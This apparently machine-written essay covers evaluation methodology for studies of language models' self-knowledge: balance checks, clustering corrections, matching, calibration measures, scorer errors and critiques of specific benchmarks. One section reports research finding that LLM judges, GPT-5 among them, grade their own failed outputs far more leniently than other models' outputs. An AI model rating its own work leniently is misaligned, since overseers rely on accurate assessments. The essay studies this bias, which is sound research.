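Researchers often test whether the groups differ significantly in length, but this can miss a difference large enough to matter. In the invented test, the groups differ by 8 tokens, about half a standard deviation, which is enough for the length rule to score 65%. The standard error of the difference is 15 × √(2/20) = 4.7, so *t* is 1.69 and *p* is about 0.10. By the usual threshold of 0.05, the researcher could still write that the answers "did not differ in length".

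The *p*-value depends on the number of items as well as the size of the difference. With 200 answers per group, the same 8-token difference would give a *p*-value far below 0.001. With 2,000 per group, a difference of one token would be significant (*p* ≈ 0.04) but almost useless as a cue.

Sassenhagen and Alday (2016), in *A common misapplication of statistical inference*, found that researchers studying language and the brain commonly treat a non-significant test result as evidence of a match. They surveyed 86 articles from one journal, all of which reported known properties of their materials or participants. Of these, 58 included significance tests of those properties, and 47 of the 58 made this inference.

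They object that such a test supports an inference about the population the items came from, when the researcher needs to know about the chosen items, whose lengths can be counted. The test also doesn't measure whether a difference in length affects the results. And failing to detect a difference isn't evidence that there is none, especially with 20 items per group.

They advise researchers to match as well as is reasonable, use descriptive statistics to guide the selection, include the remaining features in the final analysis, and use larger samples. The shuffled-label test has the same weakness if the researcher treats a non-significant result as a pass, so the researcher should report the area itself in the audit.

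### Items as a random sample

The balance check concerns only the chosen items, but a researcher who compares history with chemistry wants to draw a conclusion about history questions in general, and the test contains only a sample of them. In 1973 the psychologist Herbert Clark argued that language researchers were overlooking this problem. They tested whether an effect would hold for new participants, but not whether it would hold for new words.

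Forster and Dickinson, in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, simulated such experiments. In extreme cases, tests that treated only the participants or only the items as a sample gave false positives at ten or more times the intended rate. Many researchers now use mixed-effects models, which can handle several sources of variation at once:

score = group effect + item effect + wording effect + noise

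The statistical model treats the item and wording effects as random draws, so the uncertainty in the group effect reflects how much items and wordings vary. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) uses a random-effects model to compare several language models on the same questions, including questions in related clusters.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) shows how much clustering can matter. One benchmark has 250 maths questions in ten languages, or 2,500 prompts. Accounting for similar results across translations of the same question made the standard error 1.88 times as large. The 2,500 prompts therefore carried about as much information as 700 independent ones.

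### What paraphrases cost

A matched set with several wordings per question has the same problem. Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026), in *GYROval*, give the standard correction, known as the design effect:

design effect = 1 + *ρ*(*m* − 1)

Here *m* is the number of prompts per question and *ρ* is the correlation between results on the same question. Suppose a set has 50 questions with four wordings each, and *ρ* is 0.6. The design effect is 1 + 0.6 × 3 = 2.8, so the 200 prompts provide as much information as about 71 independent prompts (200/2.8).

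When accuracy is near 50%, the standard error of the gap between two such sets is √(2 × 0.25/71), or 8.4 points, so a gap must reach about 16 points to be significant at the 5% level. Treating all 200 prompts as independent would lower the threshold to about 10 points.

| Questions per set | Wordings each | Prompts | Equivalent independent prompts | Gap needed, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 4 | 200 | 71 | 16 |
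| 50 | 20 | 1,000 | 81 | 15 |
| 100 | 2 | 200 | 125 | 12 |
| 200 | 1 | 200 | 200 | 10 |

Adding questions keeps helping long after adding wordings has stopped. A good way to keep several wordings is to randomly assign one of four to each of 200 questions, using the same assignment for the test and the control.

If the true gap were 16 points, the test would reach significance only about half the time. The true gap has to be about 23 points for an 80% chance of detecting it. *evalci* (2026), a Python library, performs this kind of calculation and can allow for items whose difficulty is shared between models.

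If every question has the same number of wordings, the simplest correct analysis is to average the results for each question and calculate the standard error from the 50 averages. Miller recommends the same averaging for repeated answers to one prompt. Sampling more answers removes only the noise within a question. In his example, where success rates are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, four answers per question halve the variance compared with one, but sampling more can never reduce it by more than two-thirds.

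Pairing the test and control results by item also lowers the threshold. If the question averages for the two correlate at 0.5, it falls from 16 points to just under 12.

*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against the usual normal-curve confidence intervals for sets with fewer than a few hundred data points, and shows that they can also fail when questions are clustered. Didenko and colleagues cite about 50 clusters as the standard minimum for methods that correct for clustering. Claims about language models in general also require correcting for clustering by model. Didenko and colleagues note that with 11 to 20 models, a nominal 5% test can give false positives 8% to 12% of the time.

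### Exact matching, binning and regression

Suppose the audit finds that history texts are longer than chemistry texts in a self-recognition test. These figures are invented.

| Length | History texts | History score | Chemistry texts | Chemistry score | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 20 | 50% | 100 | 48% | 2 |
| Medium | 60 | 60% | 80 | 55% | 5 |
| Long | 120 | 70% | 20 | 65% | 5 |
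| All | 200 | 65% | 200 | 52.5% | 12.5 |

Binning compares the domains within each band of length. Taking the same number of texts from every domain in each band leaves 20 short, 60 medium and 20 long texts per domain, and reduces the expected gap from 12.5 points to 4.4. However, the domains can still differ in length within a band. For example, long history texts might average 400 words and long chemistry texts 250.

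Exact matching avoids this by pairing each history text with a chemistry text of the same length. It makes the fewest assumptions, but matches quickly become hard to find as more features are added. Five features with three levels each make 243 combinations, more than the number of texts in either domain.

Regression adjustment keeps all the texts and estimates the effect of length:

score = *b*<sub>0</sub> + *b*<sub>1</sub> × domain + *b*<sub>2</sub> × length

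where domain is 1 for history and 0 for chemistry, so *b*<sub>1</sub> is the estimated gap between texts of equal length. This version assumes that the score changes with length along a straight line, with the same slope in both domains. It also assumes that the features are measured accurately, which is often false for difficulty. Suppose two domains differ by 10 points in true success rate, and each of these points raises the self-knowledge score by 0.8. The resulting bias is 8 points. If the measured success rates have a reliability of 0.7 within each domain, the adjustment removes only 5.6 of them and leaves 2.4.

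Another option is to weight the items. *Permutation Weighting* (Arbour, Dimmery and Sondhi, 2019) uses a classifier to calculate weights that balance the groups. A chemistry text would get more weight the more it resembles the typical history text. This avoids discarding items outright, but a few heavily weighted ones can dominate the result.

Sassenhagen and Alday recommend matching first and then adjusting for the remaining differences by regression. Closer matching leaves less for the regression to correct, so a wrong assumption about the slope causes less error.

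### Common support

None of these methods allows a fair comparison where one group has almost no items. Common support is the range of a feature in which both groups have enough items to compare. It was limited in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026), which tested whether models that grade outputs against yes/no criteria, called rubrics, grade their own outputs more leniently. The measure is the rate at which a judge wrongly passes its own failures, divided by its average rate for unrelated models' failures, so 1 means no self-preference. GPT-5 wrongly passed 38% of the coding tests that its own programs had failed and 1.9% of those that other developers' models had failed, for a ratio of about 20.

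One possible explanation is that judges favour text that seems familiar. Pombal and colleagues measured familiarity by perplexity, which is low when a model predicts the text well. For each of nine open-weight judges, they sorted the outputs of all 12 models into four equal groups by perplexity, then calculated the ratio within each group.

| Perplexity, on coding tests | Self-preference ratio | 95% interval |
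|---|---|---|
| Lowest quarter | 1.48 | 1.10 to 2.61 |
| Third quarter | 17.63 | 0.00 to 44.17 |
| Highest quarter | 0.00 | 0.00 to 0.00 |

They call the upper quarters unreliable because the judges' own outputs rarely fall there. The results in the lowest quarter are good evidence that familiarity doesn't explain all the self-preference on coding tests, but these results can't show how a judge would treat one of its own outputs that was surprising to it.

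The interval from 0.00 to 0.00 overstates the precision of the estimate. Pombal and colleagues calculated intervals by repeatedly resampling the verdicts, and if the judge wrongly passed none of its own outputs in the original sample, no resample can contain such an error. Their other intervals for the coding tests are probably too narrow as well, because they resampled individual verdicts even though the 5,685 tests came from only 177 problems and one broken program can fail many tests at once.

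Length caused less trouble because the bin boundaries came from each judge's own outputs, so every bin contained some of them. On coding tests, the ratio was 0.90 for the shortest quarter of outputs and 5.32 for the longest, a difference that an average over all lengths would hide.

Regression would have produced an estimate for the nearly empty bins by extending the pattern from the full ones, as the straight-line fit did for models with no rivals of similar Elo. It is safer to set a minimum number of items per group in each bin, drop the bins that fall short, and limit the claim to the remaining range.

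Some features should not be matched. Pombal and colleagues also asked judges whether they had written each output. On coding tests, the ratio was 1.88 for a judge's own outputs that it recognised and 0.72 for those it did not. If recognition causes part of the self-preference, matching on it would remove part of the effect under study.

### What tight matching costs

Namjoo and colleagues removed the TruthfulQA pairs that contributed most to the surface differences, which lowered the area under the curve from 0.715 to 0.528 but left only 476 of the 790 pairs. Negation was the strongest cue, and they acknowledge that a negative answer is often the natural reply to a question about a misconception. The remaining questions may therefore be less typical of the benchmark.

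The losses compound as the researcher matches more features. If matching on each of five features keeps 70% of the items, and the losses are independent, 400 items per group shrink to 67. Near 50% accuracy, the difference between groups needed for significance rises from about 7 percentage points to 17.

Selection can also create new imbalances. Restricting rivals by Elo left a larger share from the same developer, and selecting on noisy success rates produced a match that did not hold on fresh answers. Pombal and colleagues found that results could change direction. When they compared each judge only with models of similar quality on medical rubrics, GPT-5's ratio fell from 1.54 to 1.38, but Claude Haiku's rose from 0.90 to 1.13. Only two or three models remained in each comparison, so the ratios depended heavily on which models those were. Researchers have to repeat the audit after every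 round of selection, and they should report the result before and after matching.

### How large a hidden difference would have to be

The audit can't rule out a difference that nobody measured. A sensitivity analysis calculates how large that difference would have to be to remove the result. For a feature that an item either has or lacks, the simplest version is

bias = effect of the feature on the score × difference in how common it is

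In an invented example, the gap after matching and adjustment is 8 points, with a 95% interval from 3 to 13 that allows for clustering. A hidden feature that raises the score by 20 points would have to be 40 percentage points more common in the higher-scoring group to explain the whole gap, but only 15 percentage points more common to bring the lower end of the interval to zero.

| Effect of the hidden feature on the score | Difference in frequency that removes the gap | Difference that brings the interval to zero |
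|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 80 points | 30 points |
| 20 points | 40 points | 15 points |
| 40 points | 20 points | 7.5 points |

The formula assumes that the feature has the same effect in both groups. It also counts only the part of the feature that the matching hasn't balanced. For example, a hidden feature closely tied to length would have little effect on the comparison once the lengths match.

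These numbers are easier to interpret when compared with a feature the researcher measured. Suppose that before matching, long texts were 25 percentage points more common in the higher-scoring group and raised the score by 12 points, which gives a bias of 3 points. A hidden feature would have to produce nearly three times as much bias as length did to explain the whole 8-point gap, but one that produced the same bias as length would be enough to make the result non-significant.

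## Comparing scores across domains

Even when prompts match in wording, texts and difficulty, their scores may not be comparable, because every score has its own floor and scale. The choice of measure matters even more when the prompts don't match, since some measures make a difference in difficulty look like a difference in self-knowledge.

### Chance and base rates

A score of 60% means little until it is compared with what guessing would give. The usual correction is

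corrected score = (score − chance) / (1 − chance)

which is 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect score. If a model picks its own text out of two 60% of the time, its corrected score is 0.10/0.50 = 0.20. If it picks its own text out of four 60% of the time, the corrected score is 0.35/0.75 = 0.47. The formula assumes that a model without the answer guesses evenly among all the options. A model that can rule out two of the four texts, perhaps because people wrote them, will get 50% by guessing between the others, for a corrected score of 0.33.

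Scores on a test of self-knowledge can differ between domains just because the model answers more questions correctly in one of them, and correcting for the number of options doesn't remove this difference. In a knowledge-boundary test, the model answers a question and separately says whether it knows the answer. It scores a point if it says yes and its answer was right, or no and its answer was wrong. A model that always says "I do not know" scores 90% on questions it gets right 10% of the time, and 40% on questions it gets right 60% of the time. A coin toss would score 50% on both sets, so correcting for chance gives 0.80 and −0.20, which still leaves a false gap between them.

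A safer score is the rate of "I know" replies on questions the model answers correctly, minus the rate on questions it answers incorrectly. This score is zero if the model gives the same reply every time, whatever its accuracy.

### Calibration and discrimination

The most common measure of calibration is the expected calibration error. The researcher sorts the answers into bins by stated confidence and compares average confidence with accuracy in each bin:

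calibration error = Σ (*n*<sub>b</sub>/*n*) × |accuracy<sub>b</sub> − confidence<sub>b</sub>|

where bin *b* holds *n*<sub>b</sub> of the *n* answers. A perfectly calibrated model scores 0.

A model that states 80% confidence in every answer has a calibration error of 0.10 in a domain where it is right 90% of the time and 0.30 in one where it is right 50% of the time. It looks three times better calibrated in the first domain. But its confidence does not distinguish right answers from wrong ones in either domain, so the area under the ROC curve is 0.5 in both.

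A model can also discriminate perfectly between its right and wrong answers but have a higher calibration error than the constant model at 90% accuracy. For example, a model that is right 80% of the time, and states 95% confidence whenever it is right and 60% whenever it is wrong, has a calibration error of 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.60 = 0.16.

Calibration error also depends on the number of items. In a bin with ten answers and a true accuracy of 50%, measured accuracy will differ from 50% by about 13 percentage points on average, by chance. With 100 answers, the average gap is 4 points. A domain with fewer questions therefore tends to look worse calibrated.

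### Allowing for performance on the task

The M-ratio, the correction for performance from human research, suits tasks with two alternatives, such as judging statements true or false. There,

*d*′ = *Φ*<sup>−1</sup>(share of true statements called true) − *Φ*<sup>−1</sup>(share of false statements called true)

If a model calls 84% of the true statements and 16% of the false ones true, its *d*′ is about 2. Meta-*d*′ is the *d*′ that would explain its confidence ratings if its metacognition were perfect, and

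M-ratio = meta-*d*′ / *d*′

If *d*′ is 2, a meta-*d*′ of 1.2 gives an M-ratio (meta-*d*′ divided by *d*′) of 0.6. The standard M-ratio is valid if the task has two alternatives and the evidence for each follows a normal distribution with equal spread. *d*′ must also be well above zero, because dividing by a small number makes the ratio unstable.

Open-ended questions don't meet the first condition. For these, Cacioli uses normalised metacognitive information, which is the share of the uncertainty about correctness that confidence removes:

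normalised information = *I*(correct; confidence) / *H*(correct)

The entropy *H* measures uncertainty in bits. For an accuracy of *p*, it is −*p* log<sub>2</sub> *p* − (1 − *p*) log<sub>2</sub>(1 − *p*). The mutual information *I* is the average drop in entropy from learning the model's confidence. If a model is right half the time, *H* is 1 bit. If it is sure half the time, and is right 80% of the time when sure and 20% when unsure, the remaining entropy is 0.72 bits, so the normalised information is 0.28.

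This measure works for any answer format, but the raw estimate is too high when there are few items, because chance patterns look like information. Cacioli therefore shuffled the confidence values 2,000 times and subtracted the information that appeared in the shuffled data.

The next example uses invented numbers. In each of three domains, a model gives 90% confidence for 80% of its right answers and 20% of its wrong ones, and 40% confidence for the rest. Only its accuracy differs between the domains.

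| | 50% accuracy | 70% accuracy | 90% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sure and right, or unsure and wrong | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| The same score for a model that is always sure | 50% | 70% | 90% |
| Calibration error | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.13 |
| Area under the ROC curve | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Normalised information | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.22 |

Normalised information still depends on accuracy even after dividing by entropy, and the last row falls by about a fifth although the model's behaviour is unchanged. The area under the ROC curve stays the same here, but it can also change when the mix of easy and hard items changes.

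### A scorer that penalised long answers

All these measures depend on correct marking. The July 2026 version of Cacioli's study shows how a marking error can create a finding. Four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters each answered 8,000 factual questions at seven temperatures, for 224,000 trials. The study measured confidence as the average log-probability the model gave to the tokens of its answer, which Cacioli describes as a measure of fluency. It did not ask the models how sure they were.

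The first two versions reported that the more accurate a model was, the less informative its confidence. An automatic scorer had marked the answers by matching them exactly or closely to a list of accepted answers, and it often failed when a model put the right answer inside a longer sentence. A check against 1,200 human judgements found that the scorer had missed 53% of one model's correct answers and 26% of another's.

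Cacioli then changed the scorer to accept any reply that contained an accepted answer word for word. Agreement with the human judgements on TriviaQA, the larger of the two question sets, rose from 0.76 to 0.86, and the results changed.

| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Information before | Information after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B Base | 42.8% | 47.8% | 0.292 | 0.300 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 42.7% | 56.0% | 0.328 | 0.206 |
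| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 54.3% | 58.4% | 0.276 | 0.263 |
| Gemma 2 9B Instruct | 60.0% | 62.7% | 0.143 | 0.151 |

Mistral, the wordiest model, fell from first to third for information. The rank correlation between accuracy and information weakened from −1.00 to −0.80 on TriviaQA and to 0.00 on the second question set, and Cacioli withdrew the claim of an inverse link. Even −0.80 is weak evidence with four models, since random rankings would give a correlation at least that strong, positive or negative, a third of the time.

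If a scorer missed right answers at random, it would make discrimination look worse. Let *A* be the true area under the ROC curve and *m* the share of supposedly wrong answers that are in fact right. If the model is as confident in these as in its other right answers, the measured area is

(1 − *m*)*A* + *m*/2

If the true area is 0.85 in both domains, a scorer with an *m* of 10% in history and 30% in chemistry would give 0.815 for history and 0.745 for chemistry. The scorer alone would cause the 0.07 gap.

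The error had the opposite effect for Mistral, whose area fell from 0.855 with the faulty scorer to 0.792 after the correction. This suggests that the missed answers tended to have low confidence. Length may have influenced both the marking and the log-probabilities. Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025) prove in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* that a bias shared by the scorer and the confidence measure distorts rankings based on this area. In tests of seven scoring methods, they found that length caused such distortions and that marking by another language model was the least affected.

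The corrected scorer still makes mistakes. In a further check of 630 replies from seven models, 18.4% of the answers it rejected were correct, and this rate was 2.4 times as high for some models as for others. Comparing domains would require the rate for each subject domain, which Cacioli doesn't give.

Scoring errors can vary between the parts of one benchmark. *MIRROR* (2026), a benchmark of metacognition, compared its automatic labels with a human auditor's and found agreement ranging from 84.1% to 100% across six experiments. Nearly all the disagreements arose because the automatic scoring misread the model's reply. Human markers need checking too. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), two raters both marked requests for more information as wrong answers instead of abstentions, so the mistake did not show up as a disagreement. A later review recoded 247 replies and replaced the published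 figures. A researcher comparing domains should therefore have people mark a sample of accepted and rejected answers from every domain and model, and check their marks against the written rules as well as against each other.

### What "weakest in science" supports

The main domain result held after the correction. Across six subject domains on TriviaQA, confidence was least informative in science and technology for all four models.

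| Model | Science and technology | Next weakest | Strongest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 0.140 | Geography, 0.241 | Sports, 0.350 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 0.148 | Geography, 0.184 | Pop culture, 0.303 |
| Llama 3 8B Base | 0.256 | Sports, 0.269 | Pop culture, 0.331 |
| Gemma 2 9B Instruct | 0.079 | Geography, 0.084 | Pop culture, 0.275 |

The agreement between the models is weaker evidence than it seems. Gemma and the base version of Llama score only slightly lower on science than on their next-lowest domain. All four models also answered the same science questions, so peculiarities of those questions could affect all of them in the same way.

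The study doesn't match questions for difficulty across domains or report accuracy by domain. An earlier paper, *Quantisation Reshapes the Metacognitive Geometry of Language Models* (Cacioli, 2026), reports Llama 3 8B Instruct's accuracy on 3,000 other TriviaQA questions: 69.6% in science, 64.7% in arts, 66.8% in history and 71.1% in geography. In the earlier example with 80% and 20%, a five-point difference like the one between science and arts would change normalised information by only about 0.005, whereas the measured gap for this model was 0.174. Average difficulty is therefore unlikely to explain the gap, at least for this model, although these accuracies come from the uncorrected scorer.

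The spread of difficulty is a more likely explanation, since pop-culture questions may range from very famous names to very obscure ones while science questions are mostly of medium difficulty. The form of the answers may matter too, because a scientific term or a number may have a low log-probability for reasons unrelated to whether the model knows it.

The same earlier paper shows how much the result depends on the measure. Cacioli ran the model with its weights stored at about five bits each and again at 16 bits. Using fewer bits saves memory and normally affects accuracy only slightly.

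| Domain | Area, 5-bit | Area, 16-bit | M-ratio, 5-bit | M-ratio, 16-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arts | 0.710 | 0.680 | 0.606 | 1.542 |
| History | 0.669 | 0.672 | 0.615 | 0.470 |
| Geography | 0.629 | 0.668 | 1.210 | 0.798 |
| Science | 0.619 | 0.643 | 1.352 | 1.436 |

Science has the smallest area under the ROC curve of any domain in both formats, but its M-ratio is the highest in one format and the second highest in the other. Arts has the lowest M-ratio in the first of these formats and the highest in the second. Because the questions were open-ended, Cacioli had to treat "right" and "wrong" as the two alternatives, an approach the later study rejects. The resulting *d*′ for science was below 0.5 in both formats, small enough to make the M-ratio unstable. The domains rank in the same order by area in both formats, but some of the gaps are small. The 16-bit areas for arts and science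 differ by 0.037, with a standard error of about 0.03.

Given the science finding, anyone who uses the log-probabilities of these four models to decide which trivia answers to trust should expect less help on science questions like these. In the full set of TriviaQA questions, keeping only the more confident half of the answers raised accuracy by 26.3 points for the base version of Llama and by 17.4 for Gemma, so the differences in information matter in practice. But the science finding doesn't show that the models know less about their own knowledge of science, or that larger models would have the same weakness.

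### Averaging different kinds of score

*AwarenessBench* compares scores across kinds of self-knowledge. Li and colleagues gave 18 models 15 tasks in four groups: metacognition, self-awareness, social awareness and situational awareness. They also tested 36 people on a subset of the questions, and concluded that most models do markedly worse than people in metacognition and self-awareness.

The first two groups contain seven tasks, scored in different ways.

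| Task | Group | Score | Listed chance level |
|---|---|---|---|
| List the conditions used to solve a problem | Metacognition | F1 | 16.9 |
| State confidence in an answer | Metacognition | 1 minus calibration error | 25.2 |
| Fill in a questionnaire | Metacognition | Self-rating | None |
| Say whether it can answer a question | Self-awareness | Agreement with the outcome | 20.2 |
| Recognise what an AI can't do | Self-awareness | Accuracy | 50.0 |
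| Identify its own continuation of a text | Self-awareness | Accuracy | 50.0 |
| State the same preferences ten times | Self-awareness | Consistency index | None |

F1 is twice the number of conditions that appear in both the model's list and the correct list, divided by the combined length of the two lists. The consistency index is the sum of the squared proportions of each distinct reply. A model that names roses five times and lilies five times scores 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5. Lowering the temperature would tend to raise this score without giving the model any more information about itself.

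Li and colleagues chose this design because earlier tests covered isolated abilities, and they wanted a broad profile with tasks grounded in cognitive science. They give the four groups equal weight however many tasks each contains. For the confidence task, they mixed questions that tend to produce high confidence with questions that tend to produce low confidence. They used a separate conversation to ask the model whether it could answer a question, so that the reasoning behind its answer wouldn't influence its judgement. These choices suit a profile of separate scores better than a comparison of group averages.

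A hypothetical model answers 30% of the questions correctly, states 70% confidence in every answer and always says it can answer. Its calibration error is 0.40, so it scores 60 on the confidence task in the metacognition group. It scores 30 on the knowledge-boundary task in the self-awareness group. The model appears twice as good at the confidence task, yet in neither task does it distinguish questions it can answer correctly from those it can't. If its accuracy rose to 70% and its confidence stayed the same, its confidence score would rise from 60 to 100, although Li and colleagues describe that score as "entirely independent of correctness in the initial answer".

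Two of the listed chance levels are also hard to justify. Answering yes or no by coin toss would match the outcome 50% of the time, not the listed 20.2%. A model that was right 25% of the time and chose its confidence at random would score about 69 on the confidence task, not the listed 25.2. The listed figures may be the chance of guessing the questions' answers correctly.

Correcting for chance changes the ranking of the tasks. In the main text, Li and colleagues report the models' gains over chance as multiples of the chance level. The average gain is 0.62 times chance for recognising what an AI can't do and 1.61 times chance for theory of mind (working out what others believe). But the chance level is 50% for the first task and 19.1% for the second. As shares of the distance from chance to a perfect score, the gains are 62% and about 38%. An appendix gives these corrected gains. The 62%,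 for a task in the self-awareness group, is the second highest in the benchmark.

The models' scores on Li and colleagues' knowledge-boundary task are among their worst. Judging by the appendix figures, the models averaged about 41%, and 13 of the 18 scored below the 50% expected from guessing. This suggests that many models claimed to know answers they didn't, in line with the overconfidence that Barkan and colleagues found. But Li and colleagues chose very hard questions, and models that claimed knowledge just as readily would score high on easy ones.

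The human comparison adds another problem. In a pilot, all three people scored 100% on self-recognition and on recognising misuse, so Li and colleagues fixed the human scores on these tasks at 100% to avoid wasting participants' time. They also left out the preference task and the task about what an AI can't do, since neither transfers to people. The human self-awareness score is therefore the average of a fixed 100 and a knowledge-boundary score from 15 questions.

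Suppose people and a model both scored 50% on the knowledge-boundary questions, and the model scored 55% on self-recognition, where people's score is fixed at 100%. Averaging the two gives self-awareness scores of 75 for people and 52.5 for the model, so people would lead by 43% entirely because of the fixed score. Li and colleagues report that the lowest-scoring group of people beat the median model by 50.6%, and much of that lead could also come from the fixed score. People may also remember what they wrote, as the paper acknowledges, while models starting a new conversation can't.

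The reported human lead in metacognition is 18.1%. It doesn't involve a fixed score, but it does include the questionnaire, where higher self-ratings count as better metacognition. On social awareness, the median model beat the best group of people by 26.9%. That lead is striking because Li and colleagues removed the social questions that three language models all answered correctly, which should have made the test harder for models.

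The benchmark could support a closer comparison without new questions. The confidence and knowledge-boundary tasks use the same 453 questions, so a researcher could calculate the area under the ROC curve for both. Each model's two scores would show whether it predicts its own correctness better when it can see its answer.

### The same questions after different tasks

*The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery* avoids some of these problems by asking the same two questions after different tasks. After choosing an answer, the model must decide whether to keep or withdraw it and whether to bet that it is right. Five tasks use this format, with subjects ranging from invented words to comparing numbers. In a sixth, the model first chooses whether to answer directly, take a hint or decline. Cacioli gave the battery's 524 items to 20 models.

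The main measure is the withdrawal difference:

share of wrong answers withdrawn − share of right answers withdrawn

This is zero for a model that keeps everything or withdraws everything, so unlike the knowledge-boundary score it doesn't reward a constant reply.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 shows the paper's largest contrast between domains, with a withdrawal difference of 8.3 points on the task with invented words and 93.0 on the task with numbers. But its accuracy figures imply that it made few mistakes, with 13 wrong answers out of 98 on the first task and 2 out of 88 on the second.

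| Task | Wrong answers withdrawn | Right answers withdrawn | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented words | 2 of 13 | 6 of 85 | 8.3 |
| Numbers | 2 of 2 | 6 of 86 | 93.0 |

The withdrawal counts used here are the ones that fit the published percentages. The model withdrew about 7% of its right answers on both tasks, so the difference between its two scores comes entirely from the wrong answers. If it had kept one of its two wrong answers about numbers, its score on that task would have been 43.0 instead of 93.0. Its average over the five tasks would have fallen from 39.4 to 29.4, and it would have ranked fourth among the models instead of first. If the chance of withdrawing a wrong answer were the same on both tasks, a split as extreme as 2 of 13 against 2 of 2 would occur about 6% of the time. The evidence for a real difference is weaker than that 6% suggests, because this contrast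 is the largest among many.

The wrong answers also come from different kinds of item. The task with invented words includes six items designed to mislead, and 17 of the 20 models got all six wrong but kept and bet on those answers. The published scores imply that Sonnet was one of them. Sonnet withdrew 2 of its 7 other wrong answers, and without the six misleading items its difference would be about 21 points. The contrast may therefore reflect how many misleading items each task contains.

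The shared questions still improve on *AwarenessBench*, since a difference between tasks can't come from the wording of the probe or the scale of the score. But the Battery lacks enough errors per task at matched difficulty. If a model is wrong on 10% of items, a domain needs 500 items to produce 50 errors. Even then, the standard error of the share of errors withdrawn is about 7 percentage points when that share is near 50%.

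Some models keep or withdraw nearly all their answers, which leaves nothing to compare across domains. Five of the 20 models kept at least 95% of their answers on the five tasks, and DeepSeek R1 withdrew between 91% and 99%. *Before You Interpret the Profile* (2026) argues that researchers should first check whether a model's confidence carries any information about individual items, as clinical psychologists check for distorted answers before reading a personality test. It finds no such information in either of these response styles. Small differences between domains in such a model shouldn't be read as a profile of its self-knowledge.

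The Battery also reports that models' accuracy and sensitivity rankings are "largely inverted", and cites the inverse link in Cacioli's other study as independent support. The scorer correction removed that support. The Battery's own correlation between accuracy and the average withdrawal difference is only 0.16.

### Which comparisons permit which claims

A study can match its prompts well for one comparison and poorly for another. Kale, in *Mirage of Mastery* (2026), had four models write technical problems that they judged feasible. Kale then changed the terminology, translated the instructions and altered the numbers by about 15%, and asked each model to answer the altered versions of its own problems or mark them as infeasible. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 rejected 79% of the altered problems, Mistral Large 58% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 46%. Because each model had accepted the original problems,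 the rejections are good evidence that feasibility judgements depend on wording and numbers, though translation may have made some problems harder.

Kale also ranks the domains and names science and medicine as those where memorised problems inflate self-knowledge most. Each domain has its own 34 problems per model, and these aren't matched across domains for difficulty or style. The average rejection rate is 84% in science but 61% in both medicine and technology, so even the unmatched figures don't set medicine apart from technology.

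The table lists what a researcher can claim from each degree of matching, assuming accurate scoring and enough items.

| What matches across domains | Example | Claim it permits |
|---|---|---|
| Only a broad label, such as "awareness" | The group averages in *AwarenessBench* | How far a model exceeds a suitable floor on each task, without ranking the groups |
| The question and the measure | *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery* | The model's choices separate right from wrong answers better on one set of items than on another |
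| The measure and the source of the questions | Cacioli's trivia domains | This confidence signal is less useful for these questions in these models |
| Each item and its altered version, within a domain only | Kale's altered problems | The alteration changes the model's judgement in that domain |
| The question, the measure, the spread of difficulty and the surface cues | History and chemistry questions drawn equally from each difficulty band, then audited | The domains differ in discrimination, and the matched features don't explain it |
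| All of these, with a control in each domain | The difference of differences | The model's advantage over the control differs between domains, if the control absorbs the same nuisance effects in both |
| The tasks and texts, but not the kind of self-knowledge | Authorship and success questions about the same programming tasks | The model beats an outside predictor at one kind and not at the other, without saying how much better it is |
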